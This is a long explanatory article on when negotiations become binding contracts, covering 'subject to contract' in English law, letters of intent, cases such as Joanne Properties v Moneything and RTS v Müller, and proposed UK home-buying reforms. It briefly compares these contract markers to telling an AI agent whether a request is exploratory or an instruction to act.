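# "Subject to Contract", Letters of Intent and When Words Become Binding: From Contract Negotiations to Instructions Given to AI Agents

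## How words become binding, and what a marker does

Most contracts begin as talk and go through drafts before they become binding, meaning that a court would make a party who backs out perform the deal or pay for breaking it. People want to speak freely and change their minds until that point, and to rely on each other afterwards. They therefore use markers, which are agreed words, clauses, modes or acts that show whether a statement is provisional or final. A signature is a marker, and so is the phrase "subject to contract" at the top of a letter. People who give work to AI agents, which can edit files, send messages or buy goods as well as answer questions, now need markers too.

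Suppose a woman selling a van tells a neighbour, "I'd take 10,000 for it," and he answers, "Done. I'll send the paperwork." The next morning a dealer offers her 12,000. Can she sell to the dealer, or has she already sold the van?

### Offer, acceptance and the reasonable listener

A contract normally forms when one person makes an offer and another accepts it. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), Brody accepts Susan's offer to sell him a canoe at a set price, which gives them both new legal rights and duties. Unlike a sign of interest, an offer has to give the listener good reason to think that saying yes will form a contract.

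"I'd take 10,000" could be an offer, or the owner could just be thinking aloud about price. If it is an offer, "Done" accepts it. If not, "Done" is at most an offer from the neighbour, which the owner has not yet accepted. If the neighbour had said "9,500 and we have a deal", he would have made a counter-offer. In ordinary contract law, a counter-offer ends the offer it answers, so he could not accept at 10,000 the next day.

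Her private intention does not decide the point. Courts once looked for "a meeting of the minds", but modern courts look at what each party outwardly showed. CALI's *Contract Formation*, a chapter of an open American textbook, illustrates the change with *Lucy v. Zehmer*. A Virginia couple signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell their farm for $50,000, and later said it was a joke. The state's highest court enforced the sale in 1954 because the buyer had reasonably taken them at their word.

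Courts use an objective test to decide whether parties have made a binding contract. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG*, a UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Clarke (2010) said the answer depends on what the parties communicated by words or conduct, whatever their state of mind. A court asks whether those communications show that the parties intended to create legal relations and had agreed every term that they, or the law, regarded as essential. The court interprets the communications as a reasonable observer who knows the setting would, so the same words can carry different weight between two solicitors and between two neighbours.

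The test has a limit when the outward signs fit two meanings. If the woman owns two vans, she may mean the old one while he means the new one. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of American contract rules reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formation*, they have no contract if neither knew or had reason to know what the other meant. If she knew which van he meant and kept quiet, while he did not know she meant the other, his meaning prevails.

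### Two questions that courts keep apart

Arguments about whether a deal exists usually mix the question of whether the parties meant to be bound with the question of whether the terms were complete enough for a court to enforce. In *Joanne Properties Ltd v Moneything Capital & Anr*, Lord Justice Lewison (2020) reversed a trial judge who had failed to separate these questions. Nearly all the judge's reasons for finding a contract, such as the fact that only administrative details remained, concerned whether the terms were complete, not whether the parties had meant to be bound.

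Parties may agree on every term but intend not to be bound until they sign, or they may commit themselves while some terms are still open. The van owner and her neighbour have not discussed a delivery date or a method of payment, but a court could easily fill those gaps if it found that they had intended to be bound.

Whether a deal binds once the parties have agreed the "essential" terms depends on what "essential" means, as Lord Justice Lloyd explained in *Pagnan v Feed Products*, an English case of 1987 that Clarke quotes at length. The statement is true if essential terms are those without which nobody could enforce the contract, but circular if they are those that the parties themselves made a condition of commitment. It is false if they are the terms that a judge thinks important, because the parties may bind themselves now and leave even important matters for later. Lloyd added that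 the more important a term is, the less likely the parties are to have left it for later.

### When a signature counts

A contract generally does not have to be written or signed. The Restatement sections collected in Davis's *Contracts in United States Common Law* provide that a promise may be spoken, written or inferred from conduct. *Statute of Frauds*, a textbook chapter from the Grossmont-Cuyamaca Community College District, gives the example of an oral promise to pay a fashion model $1 million for a photograph, which is legally as good as one the parties signed "in the presence of twenty bishops".

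Legislatures have made exceptions. The oldest is the English Statute of Frauds of 1677, which Parliament passed to stop people from suing on contracts that never existed. Sales of land remain the standard case. In England both parties must sign a document that contains all the agreed terms, and American states also require a signed writing. The United States kept a rule for goods as well. According to teaching slides from the University of Göttingen, the threshold was ten pounds in 1677 and is $500 today, and the document needs only a signature, the quantity and some sign that a sale took place. England repealed its rule for goods in 1954. So if the van conversation was spoken in Ohio, the owner could resist a claim until she had signed something or taken the neighbour's money, but in Kent she could not rely on the lack of a signed document.

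Where no statute requires a signature, the parties can require one themselves. Under section 21, one of two Restatement sections that govern this, a contract can form without anyone intending legal consequences, but a party who shows an intention that a promise should have none may prevent it from forming (quoted in full in Lowenstein, *It's a Deal*, 2018). English courts require an intention to create legal relations but presume it in business dealings, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

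Under Section 27, words that would otherwise conclude a contract still do so when the parties also plan a formal document, unless the circumstances show that they were only negotiating. The result depends on the purpose the parties gave that document. A nineteenth-century Maine court, in a passage that appears in Chest of Books' *Agreements Preliminary To Written Contracts*, asked whether they saw it "merely as a convenient memorial" of a bargain already made or as the step that would make it. The court also gave some weight to what a party privately intended, which a modern court would disregard.

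LexisNexis' *Drafting Advice*, a guide for American lawyers, uses the rule to warn about "accidental contracting". There is no contract yet if one party knows, or has reason to know, that the other is waiting for something more, such as a signed document, approval from head office or an answer on an open point. The parties risk making a contract by accident when they agree on everything that matters and expect to sign something later, but never tell each other whether the deal depends on signing.

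On the words alone, the neighbour has the stronger argument about the van. "Done" comes first and sounds final, and "I'll send the paperwork" sounds like a promise to record what they have just agreed. "Sounds good, let's sign something at the weekend" would suggest that they were not yet bound.

### The four states of a half-made deal

Between the first conversation and the last signature, a deal can be in one of four legal states, which differ mainly in what a party must pay for walking away. Suppose the van is worth the 12,000 that the dealer offered, and the neighbour paid a mechanic 150 to inspect it after the conversation.

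In the first state neither side has any obligation. The owner may sell to the dealer just for the extra 2,000, and the neighbour pays for his own inspection. English negotiators deliberately put themselves in this state by using the words "subject to contract".

The second is a duty to negotiate in good faith, which some American courts enforce. The owner must try honestly to reach a final contract, but she owes nothing if talks fail over a real disagreement. If she breaks them off in bad faith, she may owe reliance damages, which repay what the other side spent in reliance on the deal (here the 150), and in some circumstances she may owe more.

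In the third state the parties already have a binding deal and will put it in a document later. An owner who sells to the dealer now owes expectation damages of 2,000, the sum that puts the neighbour where the completed deal would have put him. She also cannot escape by refusing to agree on the remaining details. According to Lloyd's summary in *Pagnan*, the existing contract stands even if the parties fail to settle the further terms, unless that failure makes the contract as a whole unworkable or too uncertain to enforce.

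The last state is the definitive agreement, the full signed contract that the parties expected would conclude the deal. Walking away has the same consequences as in the third state. The parties may still dispute what the contract means, but they seldom dispute whether they have one.

A letter of intent records what the parties plan to agree. It can put them in any of the first three states, and sometimes in the fourth. Baker Donelson's *Letters of Intent* summarises a ruling in which Maryland's highest court sorted such letters by their wording. In some, the signatories expressly refuse to be bound until there is a formal document. Others contain every material term and state that they are binding. Most disputes concern the letters in between, which either list points still to be settled or cover the necessary terms and don't mention the rest.

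### What a marker is for

The legal theorist Lon Fuller gave the classic account of why parties need a recognised way to say whether they are bound. Fuller's article *Consideration and Form* (1941) concerned consideration, the common-law rule that a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return. Fuller argued that the rule works partly as a formality, like a wax seal, and that formalities do three jobs. They supply evidence of the agreement, make people pause before promising, and give people a recognised way to signal the legal effect they want, which Fuller called the channelling function. Fuller compared this last job to language, in a passage that CALI's *Bargain or Gift?* reprints. A speaker who wants to be understood has to force "the raw material of meaning into defined and recognizable channels", and a person planning a transaction must likewise fit a loose purpose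 into a form, such as a lease or a sealed contract, whose effect others already know. Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, takes Fuller's point to be that people can organise their behaviour around a very clear line between promises that courts will enforce and promises that they will not.

A drawback of a clear line, Kennedy notes, is that a person who fails to use a required form loses the legal effect, however plain their intention. Fuller conceded that legal forms, like words, are safe only when used by people who understand their effects, so a marker protects experienced negotiators better than beginners.

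Markers can also lose their effect. The seal once involved hot wax, a ritual and an object that stood for its owner, and few people could have used one without thinking. The contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg, in an extract that CALI also prints, described how it shrank to a printed word or the initials "L.S.", which hardly any signatory noticed or understood, and most American states took away its old legal force. The change mattered in *In re Greene*, decided in New York in 1930. A married man had promised his former lover, in a document under seal, $1,000 a month and other benefits, and stopped paying in 1928. He was bankrupt by the time he faced her claim for $375,700. Judge Woolsey said that the seal would have decided the case in her favour a hundred years earlier. Under the New York law of 1930, it only raised a presumption that she had given something in exchange. The evidence rebutted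 that presumption, and her claim failed.

The woman in *Greene* wanted a binding deal and did not have one. A marker guards against that error and against being bound too early. TAG Alliances' *Construction & Real Estate* pairs two Maryland disputes over letters of intent, one for each error.

In *Cochran v. Norkunas* (2007), the buyers and the seller of a Baltimore house signed a letter of intent that set out the business terms. According to the opinion on the Maryland Courts website, the buyers argued that a signed letter with every essential term was enough to form a contract. The court disagreed because the letter provided that a standard form contract would follow, and a reasonable reader would have expected a formal offer to come with it. The buyers had no claim to the house, and the seller kept it.

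In the later *Falls Garden* case, some homeowners had signed a letter of intent for a lease and wanted to testify that they had expected to be bound only when they signed the lease itself. The trial judge refused to hear that evidence, the higher court approved, and the letter bound them. Both letters referred to a later document, and one sentence in either about whether it was binding before that document existed would probably have prevented the lawsuit.

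The loss therefore falls on a different party in each case. A party bound too early must perform a bargain it was still considering, or pay the other side what the bargain was worth to them. A party that wrongly believes it has a deal loses the bargain and whatever it spent in the meantime, while the other side stays free to take a better price.

The same question arises between a person and an AI agent, because the agent can act on the person's words at once. "Can we get rid of the old backups?" may be an exploratory request, which asks only for an answer or a proposal, or an execution instruction, which authorises the agent to delete them. An execution instruction gives the agent a power to act that the person can withdraw, so it is an authorisation and not a contract with the agent. A contract becomes relevant only when the agent uses that power to deal with someone else, such as a shop.

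## "Subject to contract" in English practice: Joanne Properties v Moneything

English solicitors write "subject to contract" on a letter or email to show that nothing in it binds their client yet. *Joanne Properties* is the 2020 appeal in which Lord Justice Lewison separated the questions of intention and completeness. Two solicitors had used the phrase for weeks while trying to settle a lawsuit, and then one answered the other's figure with "Agreed". The trial judge held that this settled the case, but the Court of Appeal held that it did not.

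### An email that began "Agreed"

Joanne Properties owned a building in Wandsworth, London, and had borrowed against it from Moneything. When Joanne fell into arrears, Moneything appointed receivers in December 2018 to take charge of the building. Joanne sued to cancel the loan, alleging undue influence (improper pressure or an abuse of trust). In January 2019 the two sides settled part of the dispute by signing a formal agreement to sell the building and set aside £140,000 of the proceeds until they knew who was entitled to it.

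Their solicitors spent that summer negotiating over the £140,000. Mr Irvine, for Moneything, first used "subject to contract" in an email of 29 May, and most of the offers that followed were marked both "subject to contract" and "without prejudice". The words "without prejudice" generally stop either side from showing a settlement offer to the trial judge.

On 11 July Mr Goldberg, for Joanne, proposed by telephone that Moneything take £72,000. In his note of the call, Irvine recorded "a firm offer" that would conclude the matter if Moneything accepted it, apart from the mechanics of releasing the money. Irvine made a counter-offer by email, saying that his clients would take £75,000, "mechanics and terms to be agreed". Goldberg replied later that day, beginning with "Agreed" and adding that he would consult Joanne's barrister, who was away, and then send a proposal "to achieve the desired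 end". Both emails were headed "without prejudice and subject to contract".

Joanne changed solicitors soon afterwards. On 24 July Irvine wrote to the new solicitor, Mr Smith, saying he trusted they both understood the claim to be settled. He enclosed a draft consent order, the document with which a court ends a case on agreed terms. The draft contained several terms the solicitors had never discussed. Irvine again headed his letter "subject to contract", this time in bold capitals. He chased Smith twice in August, and at the end of September Moneything asked the court to make the order anyway. Smith then answered that there was no binding settlement, because the solicitors had negotiated subject to contract.

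In December 2019, Anthony Metzer QC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, ruled that the parties had reached a concluded agreement on 11 July. Joanne argued on appeal that this ruling undermined a long-established principle of the common law, according to the summary in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Joanne Properties Ltd –v- Moneything Capital Ltd & anr* (2020). All three appeal judges agreed with Joanne.

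### Where the label came from

The principle grew out of sales and leases of land. In *Winn v Bull* (1877), a prospective tenant had agreed in writing to take a house "subject to the preparation and approval of a formal contract". The landlord asked the court to enforce the agreement, but Sir George Jessel refused because an agreement made subject to a formal contract "means what it says". When the parties have not said so, a court must ask, as the Maine judges did, whether the later document was to record the bargain or to create it.

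Courts elsewhere read the words in the same way. The High Court of Australia (1954) considered a farm sale "subject to the preparation of a formal contract of sale" acceptable to the seller's solicitors. It held that such phrases normally make the agreed terms the basis for a future contract, not a contract in themselves.

By the 1970s the phrase was routine. In a passage of *Tiverton Estates v Wearwell* that Lewison quotes, Lord Denning said that a solicitor instructed in a land sale opens the correspondence with a "subject to contract" letter, confident that it protects the client from whatever the client has said in conversation. According to a summary of the case, Denning also thought it vital that courts should not dilute the phrase.

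In a house sale, the seller and buyer usually each sign one of two identical copies of the formal contract, which their solicitors then swap in a step called exchange of contracts. The Court of Appeal decided in *Eccles v Bryant* (1948) that a sale proceeding subject to contract remains in negotiation until exchange. Either party may therefore refuse to go ahead up to the last moment, as a judge later explained in *Domb and another v Isoz*, reported in Estates Gazette.

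Lewison gave the modern definition of "subject to contract" in *Generator Developments v Lidl* (2018) and repeated it in *Joanne*. The phrase means that neither party intends to be bound "either in law or in equity" until they make a formal contract, and that each reserves the right to withdraw until then. English courts developed equity to prevent unfair results where the ordinary law gives no remedy, so the words "in equity" also affect a party who has spent money in the hope of a deal.

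Judges have applied the principle to machinery contracts and to the settlement of a shipbuilding claim, so Moneything could not argue that it covered only contracts for land. Lewison held that when parties negotiate to settle a lawsuit, the consent order takes the place of the formal contract, and Joanne and Moneything never agreed on one.

### One label covers the whole negotiation

During a long negotiation, people can forget to repeat the words "subject to contract". The Court of Appeal dealt with that problem in *Sherbrooke v Dipple*, reported in 1981, a dispute over a corner of a garden in Dorset. An elderly woman had let a couple, the Dipples, keep their caravan there. After she died, her executors' solicitors wrote to Mr Dipple in January 1975 offering him the plot for £200, "subject to contract". He did not find the money by the date they discussed. In March 1976 he brought £200 in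 cash to the solicitors' office, and they then wrote to him that the new owner would sell on two conditions, about a fence and some huts. This second letter did not say "subject to contract". Dipple said that he had accepted both conditions in conversation, and the county court judge held that there was a contract.

The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, and the Dipples had to give up the plot. Denning said the opening letter had imposed an "overriding initial condition" on everything that followed. The judgments, printed in Estates Gazette's *Sherbrooke and another v Dipple and another (Baines, third party)*, also explain why agreement on every point makes no difference. Parties who are ready to exchange contracts have already agreed on everything, yet they still intend to wait for the exchange. Lord Justice Templeman added that people in negotiations labelled "subject to contract" often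 talk as if they had a contract, because "everybody looks on the bright side".

Parties usually end the label's effect by making the formal contract. Otherwise, under a test that Mr Justice Brightman stated in 1972 and the Court of Appeal adopted in *Sherbrooke*, both parties must expressly agree to remove the qualification, or such an agreement must be "necessarily implied". Express removal takes one sentence from each side, such as "These terms are no longer subject to contract and bind us from today." Goldberg's "Agreed" did not remove the label, because it accepted a figure and left the heading in place.

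Implied removal of the "subject to contract" label is rarer than express removal. In *Joanne*, Lewison required a clear factual basis for inferring that the parties must have intended to drop the label, so conduct that is merely consistent with a binding deal is not enough. He mentioned a 2009 High Court case in which the judge found that the label had been removed by implication, but did not say whether the judge was right on the facts. Starting work before anyone signs can also waive the label, but Joanne and Moneything had only exchanged letters.

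Occasionally the context shows that the parties did not use the phrase in its normal sense. A case report in Estates Gazette describes a land agreement that Mr Justice Nourse held to be binding despite the words "subject to contract". The agreement required the owners' solicitors to submit a contract, the developers' solicitors to approve it subject only to reasonable amendments, and both sides to exchange it. A right to withdraw would have made those duties pointless, and Nourse called the context exceptional.

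### The deputy judge's five reasons

Metzer gave five reasons for finding a settlement. Lewison did not sort them one by one, but four plainly go to completeness:

- the £140,000 was the only real issue left in dispute;
- the letters referred to a full and final settlement, not a partial one;
- nobody had mentioned any other terms;
- the administrative points still open did not matter to the settlement.

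If all four were right, Joanne and Moneything had nothing important left to discuss. That would also be true of a buyer and seller just before they exchange contracts, when neither is yet bound. The reference to a "full and final" settlement describes how much of the dispute the deal would cover once it was made, not whether the parties had committed to it.

The remaining reason did concern intention. Mr Sekar, the person behind Joanne, privately believed that the dispute was over, but his belief was irrelevant under the objective test. The rule is so strict that Joanne escaped a settlement its own principal thought it had made.

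Moneything had a better argument, based on an offer that was not marked "subject to contract". Irvine had sent this written offer on 19 June, and both solicitors had treated it as an offer under Part 36, a court procedure that pressures the other side by exposing it to extra legal costs if it refuses a good offer. Moneything's barrister said that this offer reset the talks, so that every later offer was open to acceptance. Lewison answered that a Part 36 offer is separate from ordinary negotiation, which often continues beside it. Even if the offer had lowered the "umbrella", the two emails of 11 July had raised it again. The court could find a contract only by ignoring the "subject to contract" heading on both emails, and two experienced solicitors must be taken to know what that heading means.

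Moneything lost its £75,000 settlement through this mistake, and the dispute over the whole £140,000 reopened. Its own solicitor had introduced the "subject to contract" label and put it on the letter in which he described the claim as settled. He could have asked Goldberg on 11 July to confirm that both clients were now bound, or treated the matter as open until Joanne signed a consent order.

A party can also lose by leaving out the words "subject to contract". In *Newbury v Sun Microsystems* (2013), the defendant offered a specific sum to settle a dispute and the claimant accepted by letter. The defendant later said its offer was only in principle. Macfarlanes' *In a bind* reports that the High Court held the defendant to the settlement, because an offer of that kind should have included the words.

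Parties who leave out the words "subject to contract" are not always bound. Estates Gazette's *Pretoria Energy Company (Chittering) Ltd v Blankney Estates Ltd* covers a later dispute over a proposed 25-year lease of an unbuilt energy plant. The court said the label was the most common way to avoid being bound, but not an essential one. Where both sides have solicitors preparing formal documents for signature, a court will normally infer that neither side is bound until the documents are signed. A court has much less reason to infer this when one letter names a sum and another accepts it.

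### Late withdrawal from house sales

In *Sherbrooke*, Templeman gave the main argument for applying the formula strictly, which is that it lets people "see at once whether there is or is not a contract". If courts looked behind it, they would have to rely on "odd conversations and letters". Lawyers could not tell clients with confidence whether they were bound, and a client might hesitate to discuss terms at all. The disadvantage is that either party may withdraw for any reason, including a better offer, even after the other has paid for surveys and legal work. In Britain, a seller who accepts one buyer's price and then takes a higher one from someone else is said to be gazumping.

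*Domb v Isoz* shows how one withdrawal can harm other people in a chain of sales. In February 1978 Mr and Mrs Domb were selling their home and buying Dr Isoz's house in Hampstead Garden Suburb, and she was buying a third property. Such chains are normal because few people can afford to own two houses or want to own none. Dr Isoz's solicitor thought her purchase was secure, so he agreed with the Dombs' solicitor by telephone to treat the contracts for her house as exchanged. The Dombs' solicitor then committed them to selling their own home. The owner of the third property received a higher offer and withdrew, Dr Isoz did not complete, and the Dombs had to move in with relatives.

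The trial judge refused to make Dr Isoz sell because he thought solicitors had no authority to replace the physical exchange of contracts with a telephone call. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *Domb and Another v Isoz* in November 1979, holding that a solicitor who has the client's signed copy may exchange by any effective method. Solicitors can therefore commit a whole chain within minutes, but each owner in it remains free to withdraw before contracts are exchanged.

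The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reviewed "subject to contract" agreements in 1975 and recommended no change in the law. It accepted that the practice had drawbacks but thought buyers should be free to withdraw until they had taken advice, arranged their finance and made inspections and searches.

The government now puts more weight on the drawbacks. Its *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026) says that sales take about 120 days on average from accepted offer to completion, some 60 per cent longer than in 2007, and that around one in three transactions falls through. It estimates that failed sales cost consumers about £400 million a year, and cites research by the bank Santander that puts the cost to the economy at £1.5 billion. *Homebuying shake-up* (2026), a government press release, quotes a lower failure rate from the chief executive of the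 property website Rightmove, who said that just over one in five sales across the UK initially falls through.

Neither figure shows how many sellers left for a better price. Sales also fail because a survey finds damp, a lender refuses a mortgage or another sale in the chain collapses. In its response to the government's proposals, the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, pointed to chains and delays. The roadmap attributes failed sales only "in part" to the freedom to withdraw.

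Dropping "subject to contract" from estate agents' letters would change little, because English law already requires a signed document for any sale of land. In October 2025 the government proposed binding conditional contracts, which the buyer and seller would make much earlier than they do now, for example when the seller accepts an offer. A party who then withdrew without a valid reason would pay a penalty. Suppose a seller has accepted £300,000 and the penalty is 2 per cent, or £6,000. If the seller owes nothing more, a rival offer of £303,000 is no longer worth taking, but one of £310,000 still is. The government has not set a rate, so the penalty's effect on gazumping is unknown.

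The consultation drew 1,133 responses, and 72 per cent of them favoured government support for earlier commitment. Among conveyancers, the lawyers who handle property transfers, only 45 per cent supported the idea and 38 per cent opposed it. Opponents feared that clients would commit before the legal checks were done and would pay penalties for legitimate withdrawals. The Law Commission had the same worry. The government's answer is to make sellers prepare a "sales pack", with searches and a report on the home's condition, before listing it. Ministers promise not to bring in compulsory binding contracts until these packs are established.

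The roadmap, published on 19 June 2026, schedules legislation by the end of this Parliament, "when parliamentary time allows". From 2027 officials plan to work out the penalties, the valid reasons for withdrawing and a way to resolve disputes. Until then the government will encourage people to use voluntary reservation agreements, in which a buyer and seller commit early. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, fewer sales fail in Scotland, where contracts already bind earlier.

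Andy Burnham became Prime Minister the month after the roadmap appeared. The housing minister's statement of 12 October, *Improving housing availability and affordability* (Pennycook, 2026), listed plans to license property agents but did not mention binding contracts. Two weeks later, *Government plans £116m property transaction cost savings* (Loc, 2026) reported that ministers were still committed to binding contracts.

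The reform would give up some of the clarity that Templeman valued. A seller today needs no reason to withdraw, so the parties cannot dispute whether a reason is good enough. Respondents wanted exceptions for death or illness, newly discovered facts about the property and major changes in a party's finances, and parties could argue about whether a particular case qualifies. Law360's *Homebuying Reforms May Spark Disputes Over Exiting Deals* reports that lawyers expect such disputes.

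### Money spent in reliance on a labelled deal

A party who has spent money on a deal marked "subject to contract" may seek relief in equity, usually through estoppel. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on an assurance if they encouraged another person to rely on it and that person was left worse off as a result.

The leading case is *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Humphreys Estate* (1987), decided by the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong government and a property company had agreed in principle, subject to contract, to exchange 83 flats for the right to develop government land. The government moved civil servants into the flats and spent money on them before the company withdrew. The government showed that it had acted to its detriment and that the company knew this, but it lost because it had only hoped that the company would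 go through with the exchange. The company had done nothing to make it believe that the right to withdraw was gone. Templeman, who gave the judgment, thought it possible but unlikely that a negotiation labelled "subject to contract" could someday support an estoppel.

An assurance given without the words "subject to contract" can be binding. In *JT Developments v Quinn and Another* (1990), a landlord told the occupier of a shop that it would grant a lease on the same terms as a neighbouring tenant's. The occupier improved the premises in reliance on this, and the court made the landlord grant the lease. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson distinguished the Hong Kong case because the words "subject to contract" were expressly used there.

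*Generator Developments v Lidl* tested the rule in a dispute between two companies that had lawyers. The developer Generator and the supermarket chain Lidl planned a joint project on a £6.81 million site in Essex. Lidl would buy the land, and Generator would later take it over, build on it and lease a store back to Lidl. Generator spent £30,000 on legal and design work, and its relationship with the seller helped Lidl's bid to succeed, according to Estates Gazette's *When a 'subject to contract' deal is no deal at all*. Every draft of the joint terms was marked "subject to contract". After buying the site, Lidl ended the talks and kept it.

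Generator claimed a share of the land under a rule that applies when one person buys property for a joint venture and the other holds back from bidding. *Banner Homes v Luff* (2000) had suggested that the rule could apply even if the parties never intended a contract, and the trial judge in *Generator* thought that the "subject to contract" label would not have prevented the claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Maitland Chambers' *Generator Developments Ltd v Lidl UK GmbH (2018)*, it held that a party does not act unconscionably by using a right to withdraw that both sides had expressly reserved. The court also noted that the two sides were still far from agreeing terms, and that Generator knew Lidl's board had not approved the venture. The claim would therefore probably have failed even without the label.

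Generator's one binding protection was a lock-out agreement that it and Lidl had signed with the seller. This is a short contract that typically keeps a seller from dealing with other buyers for a fixed time. The agreement also stated that neither side was committed to the purchase, and Lidl completed the purchase shortly after it expired. A separate binding promise from Lidl to repay Generator's costs if the venture failed would have covered the £30,000 and left both companies free to withdraw.

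## Work that starts before the contract is signed: RTS v Müller

Unlike Joanne and Moneything, construction and engineering companies often start work while their lawyers are still drafting the contract. By the time a dispute arises, one company has built something and been paid for part of it.

In *RTS v Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court set out the objective test for a binding contract. The dairy company Müller had ordered machinery for packaging yoghurt pots, but neither side ever signed the full contract. Three courts considered whether the parties had a contract anyway, and each gave a different answer.

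### The four-week letter

RTS Flexible Systems supplied automated machines to the food industry. On 21 February 2005 Müller sent it a letter of intent for two production lines at its site in Market Drayton. The price for the whole project was £1,682,000, and RTS was to start at once so that Müller could begin full production by 30 September. The two companies were to agree and sign the full terms within four weeks, based on Müller's version of MF/1, a model engineering contract. Until then only Müller could cancel, and if it did, it would repay RTS's expenses but not its lost profit.

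RTS began work two days later. On 1 March it asked Müller to soften the production target and to cover the cost of cancelling subcontracts if the project stopped. Müller agreed to both. Nobody disputed at trial that this exchange had made a contract, but the judge held that it was temporary and ended with the four-week period. He thought neither company would have agreed to run the whole project without full terms.

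The four weeks ran out on 21 March. More than three weeks later the companies agreed to extend the period to 16 May, and on 13 May Müller's in-house lawyer extended it again, to 27 May. The companies did not extend it after that, but RTS kept working.

Meanwhile the companies were negotiating a draft with detailed conditions and 17 schedules. Under clause 48 the contract "shall not become effective until each party has executed a counterpart", that is, signed a matching copy, and exchanged it with the other. The clause worked like a "subject to contract" label. The In-House Lawyer's *Supreme Court warns* advises businesses to check their standard counterpart clauses for this effect, because such clauses look routine.

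By 5 July the two sides had settled the last disputed condition. Only a guarantee from RTS's parent company and some schedules remained, and most of the schedules were to be completed during the project. Nobody signed the contract, and RTS's operations director, Gavin Brown, later testified that he had been content to "let sleeping dogs lie".

On 25 August, after delays to other equipment, the companies agreed to install Line 1 before Line 2 and to skip a test at RTS's premises. RTS delivered most of Line 1 in early September. Müller paid 30 per cent of the price in April, another 30 per cent in September and 10 per cent the following January, a total of £1,177,400. Nobody questioned whether there was a contract until November, when the companies were already in dispute.

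### One project, three answers

The trial judge found it unrealistic to think the companies had done all this without intending to be legally bound. He held that they had a contract for the agreed work at the agreed price, but that it did not include the MF/1 conditions, mainly because of clause 48 and because some schedules were unsettled.

The Court of Appeal found a flaw in this reasoning. The draft defined "Contract" to include its schedules, and the judge had taken most of the description of the work from them. If clause 48 kept the conditions from being binding, it did the same for the schedules. The court concluded that there had been no contract after the letter of intent lapsed.

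The Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge's halfway contract was impossible. But it held that the companies had waived clause 48, so everything they had agreed by 5 July, as changed on 25 August, was binding. Clarke pointed out that RTS had invoiced for percentages of the price and Müller had paid them, which was hard to explain if the companies were not bound by a price.

| Court | Price | Limit on RTS's liability | Late or faulty machines |
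|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | £1,682,000 | None | Müller could claim its full provable loss |
| Court of Appeal | A reasonable sum, with £1,682,000 only as evidence of it | No liability under a contract | No damages for breach |
| Supreme Court | £1,682,000 | Generally, the contract price | The negotiated clauses applied, even to earlier delays |

Suppose the machines failed their performance tests and this cost Müller £400,000. Müller could have claimed the full amount under the trial judge's ruling but no damages under the Court of Appeal's, though in that case it might have paid less for poor machines. UKSC Blog reports RTS's argument that, at the very worst, RTS would have had to repay what it had received.

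Under the negotiated terms, RTS owed £42,050, or 2.5 per cent of the price, for failing the tests. These were liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance for a particular breach. Because the same clause preserved Müller's other rights, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the company could recover more.

These consequences explain why each company argued as it did. Müller had proposed the MF/1 conditions, but told the courts that they had never taken effect. RTS wanted either those conditions, which limited its liability, or no contract at all. Müller won its appeal, but got the terms it had resisted. In its July 2010 decision on costs, the court said RTS had "significantly greater success" overall, according to a summary of *RTS Flexible Systems Ltd v Molkerei Alois Muller Gmbh and Company Kg*.

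### When conduct removes the marker

Under the Supreme Court's test, parties waive a marker, or give up its protection, if they agree to enter into a contract despite their earlier understanding that they would wait. The agreement must be unequivocal, but the parties don't have to state it. A court may infer it from what they communicated and from conduct by one of them that the other knew about.

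The court also warned that when work begins before the formal contract is signed, there will not "always or even usually" be a contract on the draft terms. Nor will judges "lightly" find that the parties waived "subject to contract".

By 5 July, RTS had worked for more than four months, Müller had paid it about half a million pounds, and they had agreed every important term. Yet the Supreme Court thought that a judge looking at the position that day might well have found no binding contract, because the contract still had to be signed.

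The meeting of 25 August was decisive because the companies changed the delivery plan and nobody said that the change was provisional. RTS could hardly have refused to follow the new plan until Müller signed something. The court concluded that a reasonable, honest businessman at either company would have thought a signature was no longer needed. It considered dating the contract from the September delivery or the payment that followed, but chose 25 August because both sides were by then committed to getting Line 1 ready. It also treated the contract as covering the earlier work, including work done after 27 May.

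This reasoning can bind a party that doesn't expect to be bound. Brown had believed that nothing would bind RTS until it signed, and people rearranging a delivery schedule seldom think about clause 48. The Court of Appeal would have required a clear, express change to the clause, which is easier to apply because a lawyer can look for the document. But under that rule a £1.7 million project would have gone ahead on no terms, which the Supreme Court thought made no commercial sense.

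In *GMC Utilities Group Ltd v Sumitomo Electric Industries Ltd* (2026), the Technology and Construction Court applied the test to a deal that the parties made in two days. GMC was laying onshore cable for an electricity link between Wales and Ireland, and the main contractor, Sumitomo, had demanded payment under a bond that guaranteed GMC's work. On 7 November 2024 GMC's solicitors offered, "subject to contract", to put €3,936,366 into an escrow account, where a neutral third party would hold it. Sumitomo accepted the next day in an email without that label. GMC's solicitors replied with a letter, also unlabelled, "confirming Sumitomo's acceptance", and Sumitomo immediately told the bond's issuer not to pay.

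GMC later argued that it was not bound until the parties signed a separate escrow agreement in December. The court disagreed because the solicitors' letter treated the deal as done, unlike Goldberg's "Agreed" in *Joanne Properties*. The missing "subject to contract" heading was not decisive, since using the label once can cover a whole negotiation.

### Payment without a contract

The Court of Appeal in *RTS* had relied on *British Steel v Cleveland Bridge*, which the High Court decided in 1981 and which was reported in 1984. Cleveland Bridge needed steel castings for the roof of a bank in Saudi Arabia. Its letter of intent asked British Steel to start "immediately" while Cleveland Bridge prepared the official subcontract. The letter contained no delivery date, according to isurv's *British Steel Corp v Cleveland Bridge & Engineering*. Industrial action and changes to the specification affected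 the work. British Steel sued for the cost of making the castings, and Cleveland Bridge counterclaimed because they had arrived late and out of order.

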